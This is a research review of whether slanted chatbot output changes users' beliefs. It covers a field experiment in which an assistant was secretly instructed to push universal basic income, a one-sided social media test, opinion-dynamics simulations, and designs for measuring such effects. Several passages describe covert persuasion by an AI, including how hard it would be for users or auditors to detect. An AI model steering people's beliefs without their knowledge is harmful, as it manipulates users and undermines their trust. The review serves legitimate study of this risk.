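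Timing probably matters too. The open conversation took place just before people answered the questions, whereas they might have read a quiet argument weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents who had raised a suitable subject within a day of the survey, the quiet arguments had an effect of 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for the people they reached. Among those who had raised one within a week, the effect was 0.059 SD. Velez and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data and caution against treating it as causal, but it is consistent with a small effect that mostly fades within days.

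On average, people in the treated group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 SD), and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The co-writing experiments could not have detected such small differences in perceived bias, because nobody in them rated a neutral assistant.

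Velez and colleagues conclude that effective, unnoticed persuasion may be hard to achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions. A company could have its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice and leave. The co-writing results are a partial counterexample, since strongly slanted output moved people's views by a fifth of a standard deviation or more while most of them called it balanced. But the researchers had asked those people to write about the slanted subject.

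### Does more exposure bring a larger effect?

Cultivation predicts that effects build up with exposure. The field experiment offers two ways to look for this, and neither shows it.

The researchers asked every participant one of the UBI questions each week. The gap between the treated group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD for seven weeks, with no clear trend. It should have widened if the effects of the subtle arguments had been adding up.

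They also compared people who were likely to receive more arguments with people who were likely to receive fewer. To avoid confounding, they replayed everyone's conversations from the first four weeks to the slanted assistant and recorded how often it brought up UBI, instead of counting the arguments each person actually received. The third of people for whom it brought up UBI most often went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger.

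The experiment gives no sign that more exposure brings a larger effect, but it can't rule out that the effect grows in proportion to exposure. People in the treated group had 1.2 persuasive conversations on average. If each had the same effect, that effect would be about 0.03 SD. The top third would then have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the confidence interval easily includes a difference of that size.

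In the laboratory, repeated exposure to a small bias can change people's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, saw a slightly biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased over 300 rounds. The effect may not carry over to ordinary use, because these people had no prior convictions about the faces and saw the AI's answer every time.

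### When people discuss the slanted topic

Velez and colleagues ran another test during the four introductory weeks that resembles slanted output more closely than the UBI arguments do. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant presented the benefits of social media for mental health and didn't volunteer the harms. For the other half, it gave both sides roughly equal weight. Only the selection of evidence differed between the groups.

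The one-sided assistant moved attitudes 0.168 SD in favour of social media, about five times the effect of eight weeks of quiet arguments about UBI. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. By the final survey, nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Two of the five survey questions accounted for most of the change. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider social media harmful. The effect on the second question was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Support for banning children under 16 from social media barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that people can change a factual belief and keep the related attitude.

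The researchers had not preregistered this test, and the slant was strong because the assistant was instructed to argue for one side. People also discussed social media because they were paid to. Still, the result suggests that what a model leaves out can affect beliefs when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

### What happens if small effects keep fading?

The social media results also bear on whether small effects can accumulate over years. The decline from 0.168 SD fits a loss of about 16% a week reasonably well. If a slanted model moved someone by 0.01 SD every week and each shift faded at that rate, the total would level off at about 0.06 SD, even over years of use, because the weekly loss would grow to match the weekly gain. The total would reach about three quarters of that level after eight weeks.

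But if a tenth of each shift never faded, the permanent part would grow by about 0.05 SD a year, and after four or five years it would match the 0.22 SD gap between heavy and light television viewers. An eight-week experiment would hardly detect it, because it would be less than 0.01 SD by then.

We can't distinguish between these two cases with the available data. The final estimate in the social media test has a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.11 SD, so some of the effect may have lasted, or none of it. Velez and colleagues planned to ask about UBI again four weeks after the main survey, but cancelled the follow-up because the first effect was so small.

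### Other trials of repeated use

Few other experiments have followed chatbot users for more than a day, and those have mostly measured how people feel about the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered earlier conversations with some participants, had a profile of others based on a long questionnaire, and was not personalised for a control group.

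The researchers measured closeness to the chatbot, reliance on it and willingness to share personal information, but not beliefs about politics or the wider world. The closest they came was asking what participants found acceptable. After the five days, participants overall found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of this change the conversations caused.

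Personalisation did not strengthen the shift. By the end, people whose model remembered them found it less acceptable to seek advice from chatbots than the control group did, by 0.23 SD. After the first day, both personalised groups were also less inclined to follow the model's advice, although the gap later narrowed. This is weak evidence about slant, because the models were not deliberately slanted, but it counts against assuming that personalising a chatbot automatically makes it more influential.

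A longer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), followed 2,028 people through 21 sessions over four weeks, with a separate group who talked to the AI only once. The researchers varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with its users. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people whose AI remembered past conversations came to see it more as a friend than a tool and became more inclined to think AI is conscious. This is a change in a belief about the world, but the belief is about AI itself, and the change came from the AI's memory rather than from a slant in its answers.

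### What this means for cultivation

The field experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could win many people over on an issue by having its chatbot mention it now and then. It is a much weaker test of cultivation, which concerns a pattern running through most of what people see. Over eight weeks, the average person in the treated group had about 65 conversations, and UBI came up in about two of them. By contrast, violence involved most of the major characters in the prime-time drama that Gerbner's team recorded, so a regular viewer could hardly miss the pattern.

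A slant in a model's ordinary answers also doesn't depend on finding a natural opening in the conversation, a difficulty that halved the effect in the field experiment. If a model's advice about work regularly gives more space to careers than to relationships, everyone who asks about a job receives the slant as part of the answer they wanted. The other difficulty, faintness, might get worse, because a slant in emphasis can be even fainter than a sentence or two of argument.

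The field experiment also could not detect the effect of any slant the assistant already had, because it measured only what the extra instruction added. All three groups used the same two models, so the control group was exposed to any slant in how those models present work, crime or politics. Defenders of cultivation theory made the same point about light viewers, who had also grown up with television.

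The outcome also differs, because the UBI questions measure support for a policy rather than beliefs about the world. Someone could come to believe that most jobs will soon disappear and still oppose UBI.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to push its users left or right in general would have to change answers on many topics, which would give auditors more chances to catch it. That holds when a company changes an existing model, but if a model has been slanted since its first release, auditors have no earlier version to compare it with.

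## Can small shifts grow as they pass from person to person?

The experiments described so far measured only people who used a slanted assistant, so they would have missed any effect on the people around them. Someone whose view of social media has shifted slightly may share it with a friend who has never used a chatbot, and the friend's view may then shift a little too. An AI-edited post can also carry a slant to thousands of readers without changing its writer's mind. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of spread with mathematical models and simulations, which show how a small slant might grow if people behave as the models assume.

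### An AI between neighbours

After measuring the slant in AI-edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues put it into a well-known model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the original model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their initial opinion with the current opinions of their *neighbours*, the people who influence them. Tsirtsis and colleagues made one change, so that people see their neighbours' opinions only after an AI has altered them by editing a post or explaining it to the reader.

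The new model has three main quantities:

- *Stubbornness* (λ) is the weight people give to their initial opinion.
- The AI's *neutral point* (ν) is the opinion it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards this point.
- The share of the original opinion that the AI keeps is m, so the strength of its pull is 1 − m.

In the simplest version, two equations describe each round:

opinion that others see = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

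next opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the neighbours' opinions as seen

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the neutral point is 0.7, the AI keeps 90% of the original opinion, and stubbornness is 0.2. The AI turns a post at 0.5 into one at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Everyone who reads such posts moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516, and the next round starts from there.

| Round | Real opinion | Opinion that others see |
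|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
| Equilibrium | 0.557 | 0.571 |

One AI edit moves a post by 0.02, but opinions end up 0.057 higher, almost three times as much. Opinions keep rising because the AI edits every new post, and the people writing those posts have already shifted their opinions. They eventually level off because everyone still gives some weight to their initial opinion.

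Combining the two equations shows why Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor". In the example, each new opinion is 20% the person's initial opinion, 72% their neighbours' real opinions and 8% the AI's neutral point. The AI therefore acts like an extra neighbour of everyone, with a fixed opinion of 0.7. Its long-run effect is larger than 8% because the neighbours' opinions are themselves mixtures of initial opinions and the neutral point. In the long run, these two are weighted 20 to 8, so opinions move 8/28 of the way from 0.5 to 0.7.

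If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the general result is:

long-run shift in the average = average shift from one edit × (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − m(1 − λ))

The long-run shift is larger than the shift from one edit only if people give more weight to their neighbours' real opinions than to their own initial ones. With this AI, that requires stubbornness below about 0.47. The next table varies both stubbornness and the share of people who use the AI, assuming users are spread evenly through the network.

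| Stubbornness | Long-run shift if everyone uses the AI | Long-run shift if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The same AI can have more than ten times as much effect on one population as on another, so any forecast from the model depends on how stubborn people are.

### Simulations on real networks

Real networks are less tidy, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on connections between users of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They simulated the users' opinions, starting each one near 0.25 or 0.75. They also replaced the simple editing formula with curves fitted to the edits that Google's Gemma 3 12B made on each topic. The AI edited every post from a chosen share of users and none from the rest.

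In one set of runs, 40% of users began in favour of abortion and stubbornness averaged 0.3. Without the AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. It moved towards "in favour" as more people used Gemma, whose edits lean that way. Across topics, the average shifted more when the edits were more slanted.

The researchers then compared 60% adoption with none in many different populations. On abortion, the average always moved in the direction of the slant, by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Even a shift many times the effect of one edit can be modest, because that effect is small.

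In a variation on the model, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions moved away from the middle. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction, even though there was less editing. The shift apparently depends on who uses the AI as well as how many people do.

### Like-minded and mixed groups

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (October 2026) simulated 50,000 small-group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as "Parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children". Language models played all the people. Each person rated a statement on a five-point scale and gave a short reason, then heard from another member of the group and, in most runs, from an AI assistant. They remembered their last four exchanges and discussed each statement for seven rounds. Some groups had four very similar members,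 and others had seven who differed more.

An assistant instructed to be neutral changed the average final rating by 0.123 points in the like-minded groups and 0.069 points in the mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider attribute this to similar people pushing each other towards extreme views and a neutral assistant pulling them back. The invisible-neighbour model predicts the same thing. In that model, the AI's pull is proportional to the distance between its neutral point and the group's opinion, so a neutral AI changes a mixed group little if it is already near the middle.

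The assistant had more influence when it took a side and had a profile of each person that included details such as their religion. When it disagreed with people in mixed groups, the ratings changed by 0.123 points without profiles and 0.211 points with them. Profiles made no clear difference when the assistant was neutral. This fits the five-day trial with real people described earlier, in which personalising a model that had no deliberate slant did not make its advice more influential.

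The evidence that the neutral assistant moderated opinions is indirect, because the reported figures give the size of each change but not its direction. Since sizes can't be negative, chance alone would produce a figure above zero. The like-minded groups had fewer members, which may have made their averages noisier and exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of group.

### Would real people behave this way?

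Neither simulation measured a change in anyone's beliefs. Grisold and Schneider warn that language models flatten the differences between people and may respond to social influence differently from people. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model that other researchers have tested against human behaviour, but they tried a range of values for stubbornness instead of measuring it on a platform where people use AI. Their worked example gets about 80% of the way to equilibrium in five rounds, but a round has no fixed length, so this could take days or years.

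Readers may discount text that they think an AI has edited. If they mentally undid half of each edit in the worked example, the long-run shift would fall from 0.057 to 0.033. But they would first have to notice the editing. When Röttger and colleagues showed people AI-assisted paragraphs without saying that AI was involved, readers trusted the writers more than when they read the same writers' own work.

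People also hear from sources that the AI doesn't influence. If everyone in the example gave a fifth of their attention to a newspaper that stayed at 0.5, and that much less to their neighbours, the shift would be only 0.026.

People may also push back against an AI they consider biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held a view on economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the mistaken view fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 points among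 people who saw no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

The warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), but most of the effect remained. If a similar warning weakened the AI's pull in the worked example by 28%, the long-run shift would still be 0.045. Edited posts might provoke less resistance than these conversations, in which people knew they were arguing with ChatGPT.

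Some of the model's simplifications could make it underestimate the effect. It assumes that writers' own opinions don't change when an AI edits their posts, but the co-writing experiments found that writing with a slanted assistant can change people's attitudes.

The idea of a single neutral point is also doubtful, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. Unlike the worked example, the simulations on real networks partly avoid this problem because they use curves fitted to actual edits.

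### Does AI make people more alike?

A separate concern is that people who use the same few models will come to write and think alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review evidence of three kinds:

- **Language.** When models polish Reddit posts, news articles and essays, the results become more similar in complexity. It also becomes harder to infer the writer's age, gender, personality or politics.
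- **Perspective.** Across 1,000 runs, GPT-3.5's answers to questionnaires about values varied much less than people's answers. They were also closest to those typical of rich Western countries.
- **Reasoning.** People who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas had more of them, in more detail, but their ideas resembled other participants' more closely.

Sourati and colleagues argue that these effects could reinforce each other, because people absorb the models' style and ideas into their own writing, and developers then train new models on that writing. The convergence would also be toward particular values. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports that a related review found that models favour values such as individual freedom and fairness, and give less weight to tradition, authority and community.

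The evidence that AI makes text more alike is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people think more alike. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times is a bit like interviewing one person 1,000 times, so the narrow range of answers is little evidence of whether its users are becoming alike. The experiments on ideas measured what people produced with AI help, and their ideas may have become as varied as usual once they worked without it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking.

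Röttger and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether AI assistance makes people seem more alike. Readers' ratings of the writers varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writers seemed. AI made the least confident writers seem more confident by about 18 points out of 100, but the most confident by less than 3.

The effect of many rounds of transmission may depend on whether people stay involved. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AIs passed texts to one another 100 times with no human in between. Readers found the final versions more polished and credible than the originals, although they contained fewer perspectives and less accurate factual information.

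Mixing people and AI can make stories more varied as they are passed on. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had 879 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite a short story about John, a man who has lost his key. For 25 rounds, each participant chose a neighbour's story, elaborated on it and passed it on. In the AI-only networks, stories became less varied, and many drifted towards space and "celestial" themes. Stories in the mixed networks became more varied and ended up the most varied of all. People tended to keep John and his key, while the AI added new material.

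This result counts against the idea that adding AI always reduces variety. But it is weak evidence about beliefs, because the instructions were to make creative changes, variety was measured by comparing the words in the stories, and each person took part only once.

### Averages and variety need separate measures

Suppose half of the posts on a topic are at 0.3 and half are at 0.7. The table shows how three AIs would change the posts' average and their variety, measured by the standard deviation.

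| What the AI does | Posts afterwards | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pulls each post 10% of the way to 0.5 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Adds 0.02 to each post | 0.32 and 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Pulls each post 10% of the way to 0.7 | 0.34 and 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

An auditor would need to measure both the average and the standard deviation, because the average alone would not reveal the AI that pulls posts towards 0.5, and the standard deviation alone would not reveal the AI that adds 0.02 to each post.

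To test for mainstreaming, the hypothesis that heavy viewing brings different groups' views closer together, researchers also need to measure the gap between the groups' averages. Suppose that among light users of a chatbot, people with low incomes average 0.4 on some question and people with high incomes average 0.6, while both groups average 0.5 among heavy users. The gap is gone among heavy users, but the overall average is the same. If the standard deviation within each income group is 0.2, the overall standard deviation is 0.22 among light users and 0.20 among heavy users, a difference that a small survey could easily miss.

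Even a clear convergence could be due to a confounder, such as heavy users having similar jobs. Researchers would need to measure the gap between groups before people start using a chatbot, and then see whether it narrows more among those who use it heavily.

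## What study would connect a slanted body of output to changed beliefs?

To find out whether a model's ordinary slant changes beliefs, researchers need to know what answers people received, when they received them, and what those same people believed before and afterwards. An audit can't show what answers people received, because a model may answer the auditor differently. Dates matter because effects can fade. If a shift loses 16% of its strength each week, roughly the rate in the social media test, an answer from yesterday retains nearly six times as much of its effect as one from ten weeks ago.

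Users' messages are an unreliable measure of their beliefs, because people mention a belief only when it bears on their request, and someone who asks about burglary may be writing a novel. Conversation logs can also leave cause and effect unclear. In a pilot in which Anthropic let outside teams study conversations with Claude, a University of Oxford team found that warm replies went together with more positive users, but either could have caused the other. Claude also labelled the conversations, so if it tended to overestimate warmth in both the replies and the users' messages, that alone would produce some of the link. A separate survey that never mentions AI avoids shared labelling errors, and repeating it helps to show which change came first.

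### How many people would it take?

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% significance test, the numbers needed are roughly:

people in total, to detect a correlation r = 7.85 ÷ r²

people in each group, to detect a difference of d standard deviations = 15.7 ÷ d²

For the correlation of 0.107 between television viewing and beliefs, the first formula gives a sample size of 686, and a slightly more exact one gives 683. For the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of quiet arguments about universal basic income (UBI), the second formula gives about 13,600 people in each group. A survey of 683 people would be cheap, but it would only detect the correlation, which confounders could explain, as in the television studies.

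Surveying people beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because most differences between people's opinions existed before the study began. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between any two answers a person gives to the same question.

| Surveys before | Surveys after | People needed in each group to detect 0.034 SD |
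|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13,600 |
| 1 | 1 | 6,900 |
| 3 | 1 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,500 |

The last row averages the three later surveys, which helps only if the effect is about the same size in all of them. If the effect builds up or fades, the average will obscure the pattern needed to test for cultivation.

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on UBI, which reduced the standard error from about 0.04 SD to 0.018 SD. Without the adjustment, they would have needed nearly five times as many participants for the same precision. The experiment still had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD on its one-sided test. To detect that effect with 80% power on a two-sided test, it would have needed about 2,800 people in each group.

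Recruiting 5,600 people would be hard. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters to get 2,566 who completed the final survey, so at that rate 5,600 would take nearly 11 million invitations. About 81% of each group answered that survey. The equal rates are reassuring, because if people who disliked a slanted assistant's views quit the study, the assistant would look more persuasive than it was.

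The study also needs more participants if some of them never encounter the slant. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD requires about 1,600 people in each group if everyone encounters it. If only half of them do, the average effect halves and the study needs about 6,300 per group.

### What each design can rule out

| Design | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of model versions | Pre-existing differences between users, apart from chance | Uneven dropout, or versions that differ in more than slant |
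| Staggered release | Lasting differences between places, and events that affect all places equally | A local change that coincides with the release |
| Encouragement to use a tool | People's own choice of whether to use it | Effects of the encouragement itself, or of the tool's other features |
| Matched comparison groups | Differences in the characteristics that researchers matched | Characteristics they did not record |
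| Interrupted time series | Gradual trends that began before the change | Other events at about the same time |

Randomly assigning people to versions of an AI with different slants gives the clearest answer, provided that an audit first confirms that the versions differ in little else. A more even-handed version might also write longer answers, for example. A company could vary the slant separately by subject, so that one person gets the more balanced answers about work and another gets them about crime. Each person would then contribute a comparison on every subject, which would make the average effect easier to detect.

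A company could stagger a release and choose at random which regions get the new version first. But people in the same region tend to resemble each other, just as answers to the same prompt do. Suppose the study surveys 27,200 people in 50 regions, and 1% of the variation in their beliefs comes from differences between regions. The sample would then provide only as much information as about 4,200 independent people, although surveys before the release would recover some of the lost information.

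Real events can also happen at different times in different places. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primary elections in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. In the May states, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May, while the share in the others barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that elections increase exposure to political conversations with Claude. Researchers couldn't use the same dates to tell whether Claude changed voters' minds, because a primary also brings advertisements, news coverage and canvassers.

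Encouragement is useful when researchers can't control who has access to a tool. They might pay a random half of a sample to try a chatbot. If the payment raises use by 20 percentage points and using the chatbot moves beliefs by 0.1 SD, the two halves will differ by only 0.02 SD on average. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each half. The result would also combine the effect of the slant with the effects of everything else the chatbot does, such as teaching people facts or taking up time they would have spent with friends.

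### Assigned conditions and chosen use

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shows how one study can produce evidence of different quality. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or a free choice of subject). But participants chose how long to use ChatGPT each day, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

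People who chatted for longer were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and social they were at the start. But people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused a small overall fall in loneliness.

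People with either voice ended slightly less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But the analysis partly undid the randomisation that should make this comparison safer. It held daily use constant, although the assigned version had affected daily use, which averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Suppose the engaging voice keeps nearly everyone talking for six minutes, while only text users whose loneliness is growing last that long. Among people who chat for six minutes, the voice will then look beneficial even if it does nothing. A study of slant should compare everyone assigned to each version, however much they used it.

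The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs about the world changed. The same design could show this if the researchers varied the chatbot's slant and surveyed beliefs. With about 327 people per version, it could reliably detect a difference of 0.22 SD without adjusting for earlier beliefs. With that adjustment, it could perhaps detect 0.1 SD, if earlier beliefs predicted later ones as closely as early loneliness predicted later loneliness. It would still miss an effect of 0.034 SD.

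Paying people to chat every day also doesn't show how they use ChatGPT when nobody pays them. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), therefore combined the trial with automated analysis of ordinary conversations. Most of the users it sampled engaged in fairly neutral or practical ways, but a small group of heavy users often had emotional conversations. Research on slant could do the same, using logs to estimate how often people encounter a slant and an experiment to estimate its effect on their beliefs.

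### Matching users of social media feeds

When researchers can't assign exposure, they can compare people who were similar before some of them encountered the content. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Cultivation* with users of the social network Bluesky, who can choose among feeds run by outside developers. They studied a news feed, a science feed and Blacksky, a feed that centres Black users. Their data did not include what people viewed, so they dated exposure from the first time someone engaged with a feed, such as by liking, reposting or commenting.

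The study compared people who engaged with a feed to users who never did but had similar earlier activity and language. For the news feed, the two groups had 66,113 and 74,850 people. After first engaging with the news feed, users wrote posts that were 0.40 standard deviations (SD) closer in meaning to the feed's posts than the comparison group's were. The difference was 0.51 SD for the science feed and 0.19 SD for Blacksky.

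The researchers checked 520 characteristics to see how well the groups matched. For news, the largest difference fell from 1.38 SD before matching to 0.13 SD afterwards. That may be good enough for studying an effect of 0.40 SD, but not one of 0.034 SD. Suppose the groups still differ by 0.13 SD in how anxiously they write, and anxious writing correlates at 0.5 with fear of crime. The leftover difference would create a false effect of about 0.065 SD, and adding more users would not reduce it.

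Matching people on past behaviour also doesn't account for new interests. Someone who starts a biology degree may discover the science feed and begin posting about biology in the same month. The feed would appear to have changed their writing, although the degree explains both.

All of the outcomes were features of language. For example, users of the news feed used about 36% more angry words than the comparison group. They may have become angrier, or they may have been discussing wars and crimes, which are hard to discuss without such words. A survey of a few thousand of the matched users could have helped distinguish these explanations.

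### A word that rose and fell

In an *interrupted time series*, researchers follow an outcome for a long time and check whether its trend shifts when something else changes. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the change. They identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and counted them in 737,083 hours of podcasts. They kept only unscripted conversation, since ChatGPT might have written parts of a script.

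To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers combined data on other words whose use had changed in a similar way before the release. They didn't choose these words for similar meanings, because ChatGPT could have affected synonyms too. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the test with false, earlier release dates.

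The rise in "delve" did not last. By the final months of the data, the word was 15% less common in those podcasts than the estimate. Newer models had arrived by then, and many people had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. A study that compared only the beginning and the end would have missed the increase.

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used a word in 58% of cases if the chatbot had used it, and in 23% if it had used the alternative. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot can influence people's vocabulary. But people can adopt a word without changing their beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can change what they believe about subjects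 such as crime or family.

Studying beliefs with a time series would be much harder. Suppose half of a country uses a model, and an update moves those users by 0.034 SD on a question that divides the public evenly. National support would change by about 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that change would take polls of about 85,000 people before the update and another 85,000 after it, and the news could easily move opinion by more in the meantime.

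### Measuring exposure without reading people's chats

A company can count conversations on a subject without showing them to researchers. With a tool called Anthropic Insights, researchers can ask, for example, what kind of guidance each user wanted. Claude then records an answer for each sampled conversation. The tool tallies fixed answers and groups open-ended ones by similarity. According to an appendix by Anthropic, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and totals.

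A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong category, and the privacy protection prevents anyone from reading them to check. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Such errors weaken measured correlations. If measured exposure correlates at 0.7 with true exposure, a correlation of 0.107 will be measured as about 0.075, and detecting it will take about 1,400 people instead of 683.

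Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the tool on 250,000 US conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the conversations, or roughly 25. The earlier estimate that politics made up half a percent of conversations used a narrower topic label, so estimates of the political share can differ by a factor of ten depending on what counts as political.

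Exposure also depends on the date. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters may have few firm opinions about a judge they have never heard of. A study that measured exposure in September would have missed most of this activity.

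These percentages count conversations, but a study of beliefs also needs the number of people who had them. Suppose users average ten conversations a week and 0.51% concern elections. If the election conversations are spread randomly across users, about 93% of users will have at least one in a year. But the same total could come from only 5% of users, with the rest having none.

In an observational study, the company would have to link each volunteer's survey answers to a count of relevant conversations and a slant score for the replies. It could do this with the volunteers' permission and give researchers only the numbers, labelled with a code instead of a name. A randomised trial would need only group totals to confirm that one group received more of the slant, and researchers could compare the groups' survey answers without knowing what any individual had asked.

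### Does anyone count values outside politics?

A conversation about whether to leave a marriage or move an elderly parent into a care home would presumably fall outside Anthropic's 5.75%. Topic labels don't solve the problem, because "business operations" could cover both a spreadsheet formula and a decision to dismiss half the staff. A Stanford University team in the pilot came closer by measuring stakes, and found that more than half of Claude conversations involved people delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. But a task can have high stakes without involving a conflict of values, as when someone checks a tax calculation.

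If one in ten conversations outside politics weighed one value against another, those would make up 9.4% of all conversations, considerably more than politics does on a normal day. Researchers could estimate the real figure by using the tool to check whether each reply gives reasons for a choice and which considerations it includes, such as money, safety, loyalty or independence. They would need to test this method on chats that people can read, since a model may fail to detect its own assumptions about what matters.

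### Who can run the study?

Only a provider can randomly assign versions of its model to its ordinary users, identify which version wrote each answer, and track exposure across everyone who uses the service. Outsiders can survey people who agree to share their chat histories, or build their own service, as Velez and colleagues did. Outsiders who build a service control what it shows, but they must attract enough people to use it. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a researcher-run Bluesky feed of academic papers that attracted an average of 1,614 weekly users without advertisements or paid participants.

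The pilot gave three outside teams access to data they could not otherwise have studied. Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but could not block findings for being inconvenient. But the company found the process slow and costly, and it still chose the partners and controlled the data. The teams received only totals, so they could not have linked each user's exposure to that user's beliefs.

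The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. X is one of those platforms, so researchers could plausibly request data about its "Explain this post" button. This right applies to a stand-alone chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it lets regulators, not outside researchers, demand information.

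Neither law requires companies to run experiments, so researchers might obtain years of logs and still be unable to separate a model's influence from its users' choices. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may not adequately address the risks of AI that influences opinion by editing or explaining people's posts.

### Can people consent to a hidden slant?

Telling participants exactly how a model leans would change the result, since people resist persuasion more when they expect bias. Hiding the slant means trying to change their beliefs without their knowledge. As a compromise, Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. They acknowledge that this warning may have made people harder to persuade.

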